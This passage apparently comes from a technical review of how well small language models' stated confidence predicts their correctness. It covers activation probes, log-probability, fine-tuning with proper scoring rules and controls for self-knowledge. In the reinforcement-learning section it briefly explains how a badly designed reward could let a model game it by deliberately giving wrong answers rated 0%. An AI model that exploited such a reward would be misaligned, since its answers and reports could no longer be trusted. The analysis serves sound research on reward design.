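Cacioli compared several of these signals in Gemma 3 4B before any fine-tuning, using the 1,000 TriviaQA questions on which the model's stated confidence was at the ceiling 97.7% of the time. Cacioli trained the six classifiers on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions, one for each combination of layer (first, middle or last) and position (just before the answer or at its last token).

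| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| First-token entropy | 0.701 |
| Classifier, first layer, last answer token | 0.619 |
| Classifier, last layer, last answer token | 0.805 |
| Classifier, middle layer, last answer token | 0.837 |

Of the six classifiers, the first-layer one had the lowest AUROC and the middle-layer one had the highest, at 0.837. All six beat stated confidence by a statistically significant margin. The 0.837 is slightly inflated because it is the best of six results on the test questions. The 0.805 is the fairer figure because it comes from the classifier that Cacioli treated as the main one.

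In the same study, Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", measured as the number of correct samples out of ten. Counting correct samples requires the answer key, and someone who has the key doesn't need a confidence rating. This measure also differs from agreement as defined above. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, agreement is 100% but the number of correct samples is zero.

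The 0.999 figure is so high because Gemma's answers to the same question were usually all right or all wrong. Of the 2,000 training questions, all ten samples were right on 963 and all ten were wrong on 729. If ten samples are all right, one more answer to the same question will almost certainly be right too. The figure therefore measures how repeatable Gemma's successes and failures are, and it can't be used as an upper limit on what a developer could achieve by sampling.

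In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured agreement without an answer key. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three reasoning models and 17 question sets.

| | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
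| Stated confidence, average of eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement and stated confidence combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Eight samples gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79, far below 0.999. Stated confidence did better than agreement at the same number of samples, so the written number isn't always the weaker signal. Averaging the two signals worked best, so each had information the other lacked. Only one of the three models is small, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the averages across models don't show how it did by itself.

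### Log-probability in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters

In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) tested signals for deciding which questions a local model should pass to a larger one. Each model answered 931 to 999 questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 from TriviaQA. For comparison, Nguyen trained a classifier on about 1,000 other MMLU-Pro questions. Its only input is a numerical summary of the question, produced by a separate program, so it uses no information from inside the model that answers.

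| AUROC | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, mean log-probability | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 |
| MMLU-Pro, yes/no self-check | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| MMLU-Pro, question-only classifier | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.676 |
| TriviaQA, mean log-probability | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.717 |
| TriviaQA, question-only classifier | 0.564 | 0.512 | 0.562 |

Log-probability beat the self-check in all three models on MMLU-Pro. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.782 against 0.703 for the self-check. The question-only classifier was about as good as log-probability on the kind of question it was trained on, but little better than chance on TriviaQA.

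The self-check was at a disadvantage because the model was asked "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?" before it answered, so its reply couldn't take the answer into account. For some questions the prompt also included retrieved facts, and the paper attributes Qwen's 0.562 both to the version with these facts and to the version without them. Nguyen didn't ask for a rating from 0 to 100, so the study shows that log-probability is informative in these models but doesn't measure how much better it is than a written number.

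Asking first saves time. The self-check took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, while log-probability took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds because the model had to write its answer first. If the model is going to answer anyway, log-probability adds almost no time.

An AUROC near 0.68 brought only a small gain in practice. On average, the small models got 35.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions right and the large one 78.7%. When Nguyen sent the large model the 40% of questions with the lowest log-probability, combined accuracy was 55.8%, whereas sending a random 40% would have given about 53%. When Nguyen sent 80%, combined accuracy was 74.1%, compared with about 70% for a random selection. The gain may be small partly because questions that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for the large one too.

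### Words and token probabilities on the same answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also sorted answers into the same two categories by token probability, using a cutoff chosen on other questions, and counted how often each method matched whether the answer was right. For Llama 2 7B, the model's word matched in 45% of cases and token probability in 73%. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 63% and 72%. But both models were wrong about 70% of the time, so writing "uncertain" after every answer would have scored about 70%, slightly worse than token probability and better than the models' own words. The two signals agreed only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.37.

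Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters that accept images, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model had to name the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options for each. Ferdous repeated the test with the photographs degraded in six ways, such as glare and motion blur, at three levels of severity. SmolVLM gave a readable confidence in only one of fifteen trial replies. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout.

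Ferdous reports AUROCs up to 0.99 for Qwen2-VL's mean token probability, but the model made only one or two mistakes in nine of the 19 conditions and none in two more. With a single mistake, the AUROC shows only where that answer ranks among 99 right ones. Ferdous calls the advantage of token probability "statistically robust" in four conditions, but the model made only one mistake in each. Ferdous computed the confidence intervals by resampling the same 100 answers, so they can't show how a different mistake would have ranked.

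The conditions with at least seven mistakes are more informative:

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, medium | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Glare, severe | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, medium | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur, severe | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Reduced resolution, severe | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, severe | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

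Token probability clearly outperforms stated confidence in the first five rows, although all five use the same photographs and may share some of the same mistakes. In severe low light, which produced most of the mistakes in the experiment, stated confidence did slightly better, but the difference is well within chance. Accuracy there was 22%, no better than guessing, which limits the AUROC of any signal. A usable signal should still have dropped when the photographs became unreadable, but mean token probability fell by only 0.06. Ferdous sensibly recommends checking image quality before the model sees the photograph.

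### An estimate stored while answering

There are three proposed explanations for why the written number leaves so much out. The first concerns when the model computes its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt with the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then the request for a rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If those activations influence the rating, the model must have computed something about its confidence before it processed the request.

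To test this in Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Copying them from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating, even though its text and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings had no comparable effect. The effect was strongest at layer 26 of 62. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the rating, the effect appeared only in later layers. This order suggests that the model stores an estimate at the line break and retrieves it afterwards.

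The researchers also cut connections inside the model. Blocking the connection from the last token of the prompt to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking a connection to an unrelated token. Blocking its connection to the line break changed about 21%. The estimate stored at the line break therefore affects the ratings, but most ratings did not change, so the information must also travel by other routes.

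Log-probability explained only 8.4% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations explained much more. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer in a richer way than log-probability does. But the activations were used to predict the rating, not whether the answer was right, so the additional variance they explained could include errors and habits. The rating had a slightly lower AUROC than log-probability, 0.71 against 0.75.

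Gemma 3 27B has well over 14 billion parameters, and its ratings aren't saturated. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the copying experiment and several others in Qwen 2.5 7B and found a similar pattern, though directly adjusting Qwen's activations had weaker effects. Qwen rated its confidence in verbal categories, so the account is untested for small models that write 95 after every answer.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

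Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They fitted one set of weights to predict from the activations how often the model solves a problem, and another to predict its stated confidence. Each set defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

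The cosine alone doesn't establish this. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, and one set of weights uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The two directions are perpendicular, but the two predictions are perfectly correlated. The result also depends on how the directions are found. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine reached 0.26.

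When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, that cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with rating it. But the prompt printed in the paper asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the drop, although the prompt's wording evidently changes the activations.

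Miao and Ungar's most practical result comes from changing the model's activations. Adding a multiple of the confidence direction while the model writes its rating raises or lowers the number. On mathematics problems, a strong push upward raised Llama's average rating from 45 to 86, and an equally strong push downward lowered it to 18. They then used an activation classifier to estimate the chance of success on each problem and chose the push that would make the model write that number. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. But the information in the corrected ratings comes from the classifier, so a developer who has the classifier could display its estimate directly.

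### Components that push the number up

The third account concerns the parts of the model that produce the rating. *Wired for Overconfidence* examined Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with a shorter test of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers took wrong answers with high ratings, replaced each one with the correct answer, and looked for the components whose activity accounted for the change in confidence. They measured confidence as the model's average raw score for high numbers, such as 85 and 90, minus its average raw score for low ones.

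Most of the preference for high numbers came from a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, removed 74% to 79% of it. In Qwen2.5 3B, only three of the ten components that mattered most for the rating were also among the ten that mattered most for the answer.

These components respond to a plausible wrong answer much as they do to the true one. However, *Wired for Overconfidence* looked for them only in cases where substituting the true answer sharply lowered the rating. In cases where the true answer raised the rating, the ten most important components were entirely different. The models may therefore have some components that respond to correctness, even if these don't control the overconfident ratings.

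Weakening the ten main components improved calibration, but weakening them further can make the ratings less informative. In Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, moderate weakening reduced the ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and gave a Brier score of 0.146. Slightly stronger weakening reduced the ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. The answers were the same both times, so the ratings probably lost resolution, meaning that they moved closer to the model's average accuracy and distinguished less between questions. The paper doesn't report AUROCs, which would have shown this directly. Ordinary Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.008 on the same task without changing the model's internals.

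The three accounts are compatible, because a model could store a rough estimate while answering, represent it separately from other information about its accuracy, and then inflate it when writing the number. All three studies included Qwen 2.5 7B, but the first used verbal categories, the second measured the angles in the base version, and the third asked the instruction-tuned version for a number. No one has yet traced the whole process in one small model with one prompt.

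### Does a classifier show what the model can use?

An activation classifier is trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, and the model doesn't have those labels when it writes its rating. A high AUROC therefore shows that someone with labeled answers can extract information about correctness from the activations, but not that the model can do so. For example, Kumaran and colleagues' classifiers could also predict correctness from activations at tokens where interventions had no effect on the rating.

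The classifier may also have learned which kinds of question are hard instead of what the model knows. Nguyen's question-only classifier had an AUROC of about 0.67 on MMLU-Pro without access to the model, because some kinds of question are harder than others. Activations also encode the question, so an activation classifier can use the same differences in difficulty. Gemma's first-layer result suggests this, since the classifier's AUROC of 0.619 was already higher than that of stated confidence, although the first layer has done very little processing. Cacioli trained and tested the classifiers on TriviaQA, so the results don't show how well they would work on other questions.

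Some of the information missing from the stated rating can be obtained without training a classifier, because log-probability and entropy need no answer key. Gemma's first-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.701, more than halfway from that of stated confidence to that of the main classifier. Nguyen's log-probabilities remained informative on both sets of questions, while the question-only classifier failed on the second.

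Even so, a program outside the model computes these measures, and the model may be unable to compute them itself. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model has no access to the probabilities of its earlier tokens when it describes its confidence in words. This is true of the final probabilities, since the model receives only the chosen token as input. But it can still use the activations from which it computed them, so the information may still be available.

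Changing the activations would give a stronger reply. The copying experiment by Kumaran and colleagues shows that the model uses a stored estimate when it writes its rating, but they selected the activations by confidence, not by correctness. Miao and Ungar also pushed along the confidence direction, and let an outside classifier decide how far. A direct test would push along the accuracy direction and check whether the rating follows. If it did, the model would already be using that information to some extent, and if not, the classifier would have found information that the model doesn't use in its rating.

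If a model learns from examples to write informative ratings, and its ratings remain informative on unfamiliar kinds of question, the model must be able to use its internal information after training. It might not have been able to do so before.

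## Training small models to give graded answers

Fine-tuning can change how a model rates each answer, whereas recalibration can only relabel the ratings it already gives. In tests on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning has usually lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC, but the AUROC gains tend to be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

### What a confidence target must contain

To train a model to state its confidence, a developer needs a measure of how likely each answer was to be right, but nobody can observe that probability for a single answer. Lin and colleagues instead used GPT-3's accuracy on similar arithmetic problems. A developer can also have the model try the same question several times and use the share of right answers, or score a single answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last method works if the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is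 lowest on average when the model states the true probability.

Squared error is such a loss, and its average over many answers is the Brier score. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an answer is right, $p$ the stated confidence and $y$ the mark. As Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, show, the expected squared error depends on $p$ in a simple way:

$$E\big[(y-p)^2\big]=\eta(1-p)^2+(1-\eta)p^2=(p-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta).$$

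The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and $(p-\eta)^2$ is 0 only if $p=\eta$, so the average loss is lowest when the model states the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average loss is 0.21 for a rating of 70% and 0.27 for a rating of 95%. For the same answer, absolute error, $|y-p|$, averages 0.42 for a rating of 70% and 0.30 for a rating of 100%, so it would teach the model to write 100.

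A model that can't tell questions apart has to give every answer the same rating, and its average error is the expression above with its overall accuracy in place of $\eta$. Its best rating is the base rate, the share of its answers that are right. A model with an accuracy of 57% would learn to write 57 every time, which gives an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Training with squared error therefore produces varied ratings only if the model can recognize some feature of the questions or answers that is associated with accuracy.

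The training examples must also include answers given with low confidence. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) keeps the model's wrong answers in the training set and attaches one of five labels to each answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

### Two versions of the Gemma 3 4B experiment

Cacioli registered a fine-tuning experiment on Gemma 3 4B before measuring the model's baseline. It went as follows:

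1. Gemma answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The number of right answers set the target confidence: 5% for none, 15% for one, 25% for two, and so on up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten.
3. Cacioli removed the 893 questions on which Gemma's most common answer was wrong, to avoid training it on false statements.
4. Gemma learned to write its most common answer followed by the target. Cacioli used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.
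5. The trained model answered 1,000 other TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding.

A control model learned the same answers with the targets shuffled among the questions. When the registered version failed, Cacioli dropped the third step and trained on all 2,000 questions.

| | Before training | Filtered, 1,107 questions | All 2,000 questions | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 | 0.501 |
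| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% | not reported |
| Ceiling rate | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% | not reported |

The filter removed all 729 questions that Gemma had never answered correctly, which eliminated every target of 5%. Of the remaining targets, 87% were exactly 95%.

The filter didn't protect accuracy either, which fell by 7.6 points with it and 7.5 points without it. Training on wrong answers therefore can't be the main cause of the loss. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses a design that may avoid the problem, because it trains only the confidence score and doesn't constrain the answer.

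The AUROC of 0.774 comes from an exploratory run with one model and one random seed. Cacioli reports a gain of 0.168 from a paired comparison (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203), but the two AUROCs differ by 0.220, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Either gain would be large, and the shuffled control shows that the improvement depends on matching the targets to the right questions.

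### Why the model learned only two ratings

The trained Gemma rated 494 answers at 5%, of which 22.3% were right, and 498 at 95%, of which 77.1% were right. The ratings were therefore still too extreme, with an ECE of about 0.18. Mapping 5% to 22% and 95% to 77% would correct this.

With a threshold between the two values, Gemma would handle half the questions alone and get 23% of those wrong. Before training, it got 43% wrong when it answered every question. But a person can't use the ratings to find and check only the worst fifth of the answers, because 494 answers share the lower value.

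Most of the targets were themselves extreme, because Gemma's ten samples were usually all right or all wrong. Only 308 questions had a target between 5% and 95%. The usual loss for training on text may have added to the problem. It depends only on the probability the model gives the exact target text, so a nearby number counts as no better than a distant one. Suppose the model can't distinguish among a group of questions, 60% with a target of 95 and 40% with a target of 5. The loss is lowest when the model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding then outputs 95 for every question in the group, although the average target is 59. Gemma's token probabilities may therefore be more graded than its written ratings, but Cacioli doesn't report them.

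Cacioli says the targets come from the model's own samples rather than an outside judge of correctness, but counting the correct samples requires an answer key for all 2,000 questions. A developer without a key could train only on agreement among the samples, which is a much weaker signal. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) measured agreement among ten samples, also with Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, and found an AUROC of 0.713.

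### The reported rise on MMLU

Cacioli also tested the models on 498 MMLU questions that were not used in training. Accuracy appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. A 23-point gain in exam knowledge would be surprising after training on 2,000 trivia questions, especially since the model became worse at trivia.

The three models wrote their answers in different formats, so Cacioli used a different parser for each. The original Gemma wrote "Answer: C", the trained one wrote a lowercase letter followed by the text of the option, and the control mostly wrote long explanations.

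| | Readable replies | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 498 of 498 | 54.2% |
| Trained on all 2,000 questions | 470 of 498 | 77.4% |
| Shuffled targets | 66 of 498 | 56.1% |

Unreadable replies can't explain the rise, because accuracy would still be 73% if all 28 were wrong. Parsing errors might explain it, if the parser for the new format misreads some replies. Cacioli reports checking the original model's parser against all 498 replies but mentions no such check for the trained model's parser. Cacioli suggests that the change of format may also have helped Gemma choose the right option. Comparing the probabilities each model gives to the four option letters would avoid the need for parsers.

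Cacioli treats the control's 56.1% as evidence that the confidence targets caused the rise. That figure comes from 37 right answers among the 66 replies that the parser could read. The control's accuracy on all 498 questions could be anywhere from 7% to 94%, depending on how many of the unread replies were right. Cacioli acknowledges that the low parse rate prevents a fully controlled comparison. Both the accuracy gain and the smaller AUROC gain remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with one scoring method for all three models.

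### Training on pairs of answers

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) also keep only questions that the model answers correctly, but they add a wrong answer to each one. They argue that models are overconfident because their ratings hardly depend on the answer being rated. When they gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question, the probability of each rating often barely changed.

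Their training set starts from 4,000 TriviaQA questions. For each question the model answers correctly with greedy decoding, they sample a wrong answer from the same model, which leaves about 1,000 to 2,000 pairs. The loss pushes the ratings of the two answers apart, with the right answer rated higher, and pushes the two average ratings toward a sum of 100%. Another term preserves the model's ability to answer correctly. Because both answers belong to the same question, the model can't minimize this loss just by recognizing hard questions.

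On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.562 to 0.770 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.516 to 0.747 in Mistral 7B. Accuracy hardly changed or rose slightly in the first two models (Seo and colleagues don't list it for Mistral), so the method avoids the accuracy loss seen in Gemma 3 4B. The ratings also spread over more of the scale. Seo and colleagues trained with letter grades and a 0–9 scale, but ECE also fell when they asked for percentages, from 0.269 to 0.067 in Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA. They give no AUROC for percentages, so it is unclear whether discrimination also improves on that scale.

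### Squared error over the possible ratings

Li and colleagues apply squared error directly to the number a model writes. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model writes the rating $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, the loss for one answer is

$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

This loss is the average squared error over all the ratings the model might write. It is linear in the probabilities $q_i$, so it is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the rating nearest the true chance of being right. For the group of questions with a 60% success rate, the model minimizes this loss by writing 60, whereas the usual text loss trains it to split the probability between 5 and 95.

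The method needs only one marked answer per question. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The training took four minutes on four graphics cards. On new HotpotQA questions, Ministral's AUROC rose from 0.520 to 0.791 and its ECE fell from 0.677 to 0.103. Qwen improved much less, with its AUROC rising from 0.686 to 0.718 and its ECE still at 0.421. The proof identifies the best possible rating but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

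### Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward were only the negative squared error, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. For an answer with probability $\eta$ of being right and a stated confidence $p$, the expected reward is

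$$\eta-\big[(p-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta)\big]=\eta^2-(p-\eta)^2.$$

The reward is highest when the model gives its best answer and states the true probability.

A logarithmic score is also proper, but combining it with the same one-point bonus can reward deliberate errors. With natural logarithms, an honest rating on an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer rated 0% would score 0. Deliberate errors would score higher on average whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but removes this incentive by asking for confidence in an answer the model has already given.

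Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. The model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and then gives a numeric confidence rating.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

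A constant rating of 100% would produce the second row, since 37% of the answers were wrong. Adding the squared error barely reduced accuracy and made the ratings informative. A constant rating of 62% would have had a Brier score of 0.235. By the decomposition of the Brier score, the drop to 0.21 implies that the ratings varied moderately, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points.

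Models that almost always give the same high rating may be harder to train with reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reward ratings that the model samples. A model that writes 95 nearly every time rarely produces a lower rating for the reward to reinforce. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model on more varied ratings.

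### How much carries over to new questions

The table shows the published results, averaged over the models in each study. The new questions come from MMLU for Cacioli, MMLU and LogiQA (a set of logic questions) for Seo and colleagues, four other sets for Li and colleagues, and six sets for Damani and colleagues.

| | AUROC, familiar questions | AUROC, new questions | ECE, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
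| Cacioli, all 2,000 questions | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.62 | not reported |
| Seo and colleagues | 0.54 → 0.76 | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.31 → 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.40 → 0.21 |

The studies used different models and questions, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Reinforcement learning kept nearly all of its gain in AUROC, possibly because the model reasons about its uncertainty before giving a number. Seo and colleagues' method lost about half of its gain. On LogiQA, its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.59 in all three models, even though the ECE fell by 16 to 31 points.

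Whether discrimination improves can depend on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K arithmetic instead of HotpotQA, its ratings on TriviaQA moved closer to its accuracy (ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.100) but became no better at identifying wrong answers (AUROC was 0.602 before training and 0.598 after).

Seo and colleagues write that their method beats that of Li and colleagues in 19 of 24 comparisons on new questions, but their published averages show it ahead in 16. On AUROC alone, Li and colleagues' method wins four of six comparisons. It loses only with Llama, for which Seo and colleagues used the released model, which had been trained on HotpotQA. For the other two models, both methods used the same TriviaQA questions for training.

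Researchers have also not settled whether teaching a model to write the number works better than training a separate classifier. Damani and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.55 for a classifier on the final-layer activations of their conventionally trained model. In the study by Li and colleagues, the best classifier averaged 0.656, close to the fine-tuned Llama's 0.674. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), by contrast, a classifier outperformed ratings trained with reinforcement learning by 0.161 on familiar questions and 0.078 on new ones.

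### Methods that need no answer key

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DiNCo, needs no training. It starts from the observation that a model may accept several incompatible answers. For example, it might give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. DiNCo has the model generate alternatives to its answer, asks about each one separately, and divides the confidence in the original answer $c_0$ by the total:

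$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\big(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}w_c\,f(c)\big)}.$$

Here $f$ is the model's confidence in a claim. The weight $w_c$ comes from a small separate model and is low for alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. For the two birth years, with weights of 1, the result is 0.6/1.2, or 50%. The final score is the average of this figure and the agreement among five sampled answers.

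Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested four small models on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using the token probability from a yes/no self-check as the confidence $f$. They report that the method similarly improves confidence ratings that models write as numbers.

| AUROC | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses with written probabilities | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.786 | 0.604 |
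| Yes/no self-check | 0.720 | 0.826 | 0.702 | 0.817 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.713 | 0.785 |
| DiNCo | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.817 | 0.879 |

DiNCo improved discrimination in every model and cut the ECE of the self-check by more than half. It also produced fewer tied scores. In Qwen3 8B, 99.8% of pairs of answers had different DiNCo scores, compared with 67% for the self-check. On claims from generated biographies, however, DiNCo's AUROC was about the same as agreement alone. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a version of DiNCo that uses written numbers instead of token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while agreement reached about 0.75 for both models.

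In the first row of the table, asking Gemma 3 4B for ten guesses with a written probability for each gave an AUROC of 0.786, slightly higher than the 0.774 that Cacioli reached by fine-tuning. The test questions and marking differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the prompt is worth trying before training Gemma, although it helped the other three models much less.

Hedna (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, uses a similar normalized self-check as a training target. The system, SECL, monitors incoming questions and starts training when their character changes. For each of the next 50 questions, a frozen copy of the model answers, rates its confidence and checks the answer against alternatives. If the rating differs enough from the check's result, SECL adjusts the model's added weights to bring the rating closer to that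 result. SECL trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions.

SECL reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78% across four small models and four sets of questions. Pulling every rating toward the model's average accuracy could produce a similar reduction, and Hedna lists a trade-off between calibration and discrimination as a limitation of SECL.

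## Whether a varied number reflects self-knowledge

A model's confidence ratings reflect self-knowledge only if they depend on how that model arrived at its answers, for example on how strongly it favored each answer over the alternatives. Ratings based only on how hard the questions are in general can also vary from question to question and predict which answers are right, but another program could produce them just as well. Similarly, a teacher who has never met a student can guess that the student will find long division easier than calculus.

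A developer who only wants to pass on doubtful questions may not care where a useful rating comes from. But the source matters for mistakes an outsider wouldn't expect, such as a wrong answer to an easy-looking question, because a rating based on apparent difficulty will miss them.

Four other explanations can account for a varied and informative rating, and each has its own control:

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
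|---|---|---|
| The model judges how hard the question looks | Predict its correctness from outside | The rating adds nothing to the outside prediction |
| The rating expresses commitment to the chosen answer | Replace the answer | Any replacement lowers the rating by about the same amount |
| The rating sums up the written reasoning | Give the reasoning to another model | The other model arrives at much the same ratings |
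| The model has a general habit of rating | Ask it to rate something or someone else | The different ratings rise and fall together |

### Difficulty that an outsider can see

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a strong model would answer a question correctly. The classifiers' only input was a question embedding, a list of numbers with which a smaller model represents the question. They did not use the strong model's answer or activations. With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU.

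The TriviaQA figure is higher than the AUROC of stated confidence in any of Cacioli's seven saturated models and the AUROC of about 0.77 that fine-tuned small models reached. The answering models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it shows that an AUROC of 0.77 on trivia doesn't prove self-knowledge. The classifiers did worse on questions that require a lot of reasoning. Like Nguyen's question-only classifier, they also transferred poorly between datasets.

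In a stricter control, the outsider also reads the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3 8B on about 10,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU answers, each marked right or wrong. Qwen then separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones on other questions with an AUROC of 0.857, which rose to 0.890 when the training data covered the answers of eight models, including Llama. Such an outsider can check the answer against its own knowledge, and Xiao and colleagues found that the phrasing of the answer also helped considerably.

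Xiao and colleagues also tested directly whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each learned to predict whether their own MMLU answers and the other's were correct. Qwen predicted both more accurately, which the researchers attribute to its greater knowledge. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%.

To remove this advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers and asked only whether Llama would get the question right. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. However, always predicting that Llama would be right would also have been about 78% accurate, so these two figures are weak evidence about either model. The comparison in which both models read the answers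 is better evidence. Both versions of the test used the probability of the word "yes", not a written number, and both models have far more than 14 billion parameters.

With two models and all four pairings, an experimenter can separate self-knowledge from general ability. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC when model $i$ judges the answers of model $j$. The average advantage of judging oneself is

$$\tfrac12\big[(A_{11}-A_{21})+(A_{22}-A_{12})\big].$$

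Suppose that model 1 has an AUROC of 0.70 on its own answers and 0.72 on model 2's, while model 2 has 0.74 on model 1's answers and 0.76 on its own. Model 2 is the better judge by 0.04 on both sets of answers, and neither model gains an advantage from judging its own. Both models do better on model 2's answers because those are easier to judge. An experimenter who tested only model 2 would see it do better on its own answers and might mistake this for self-knowledge.

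### A self-report at 0.70 and an outside predictor at 0.68

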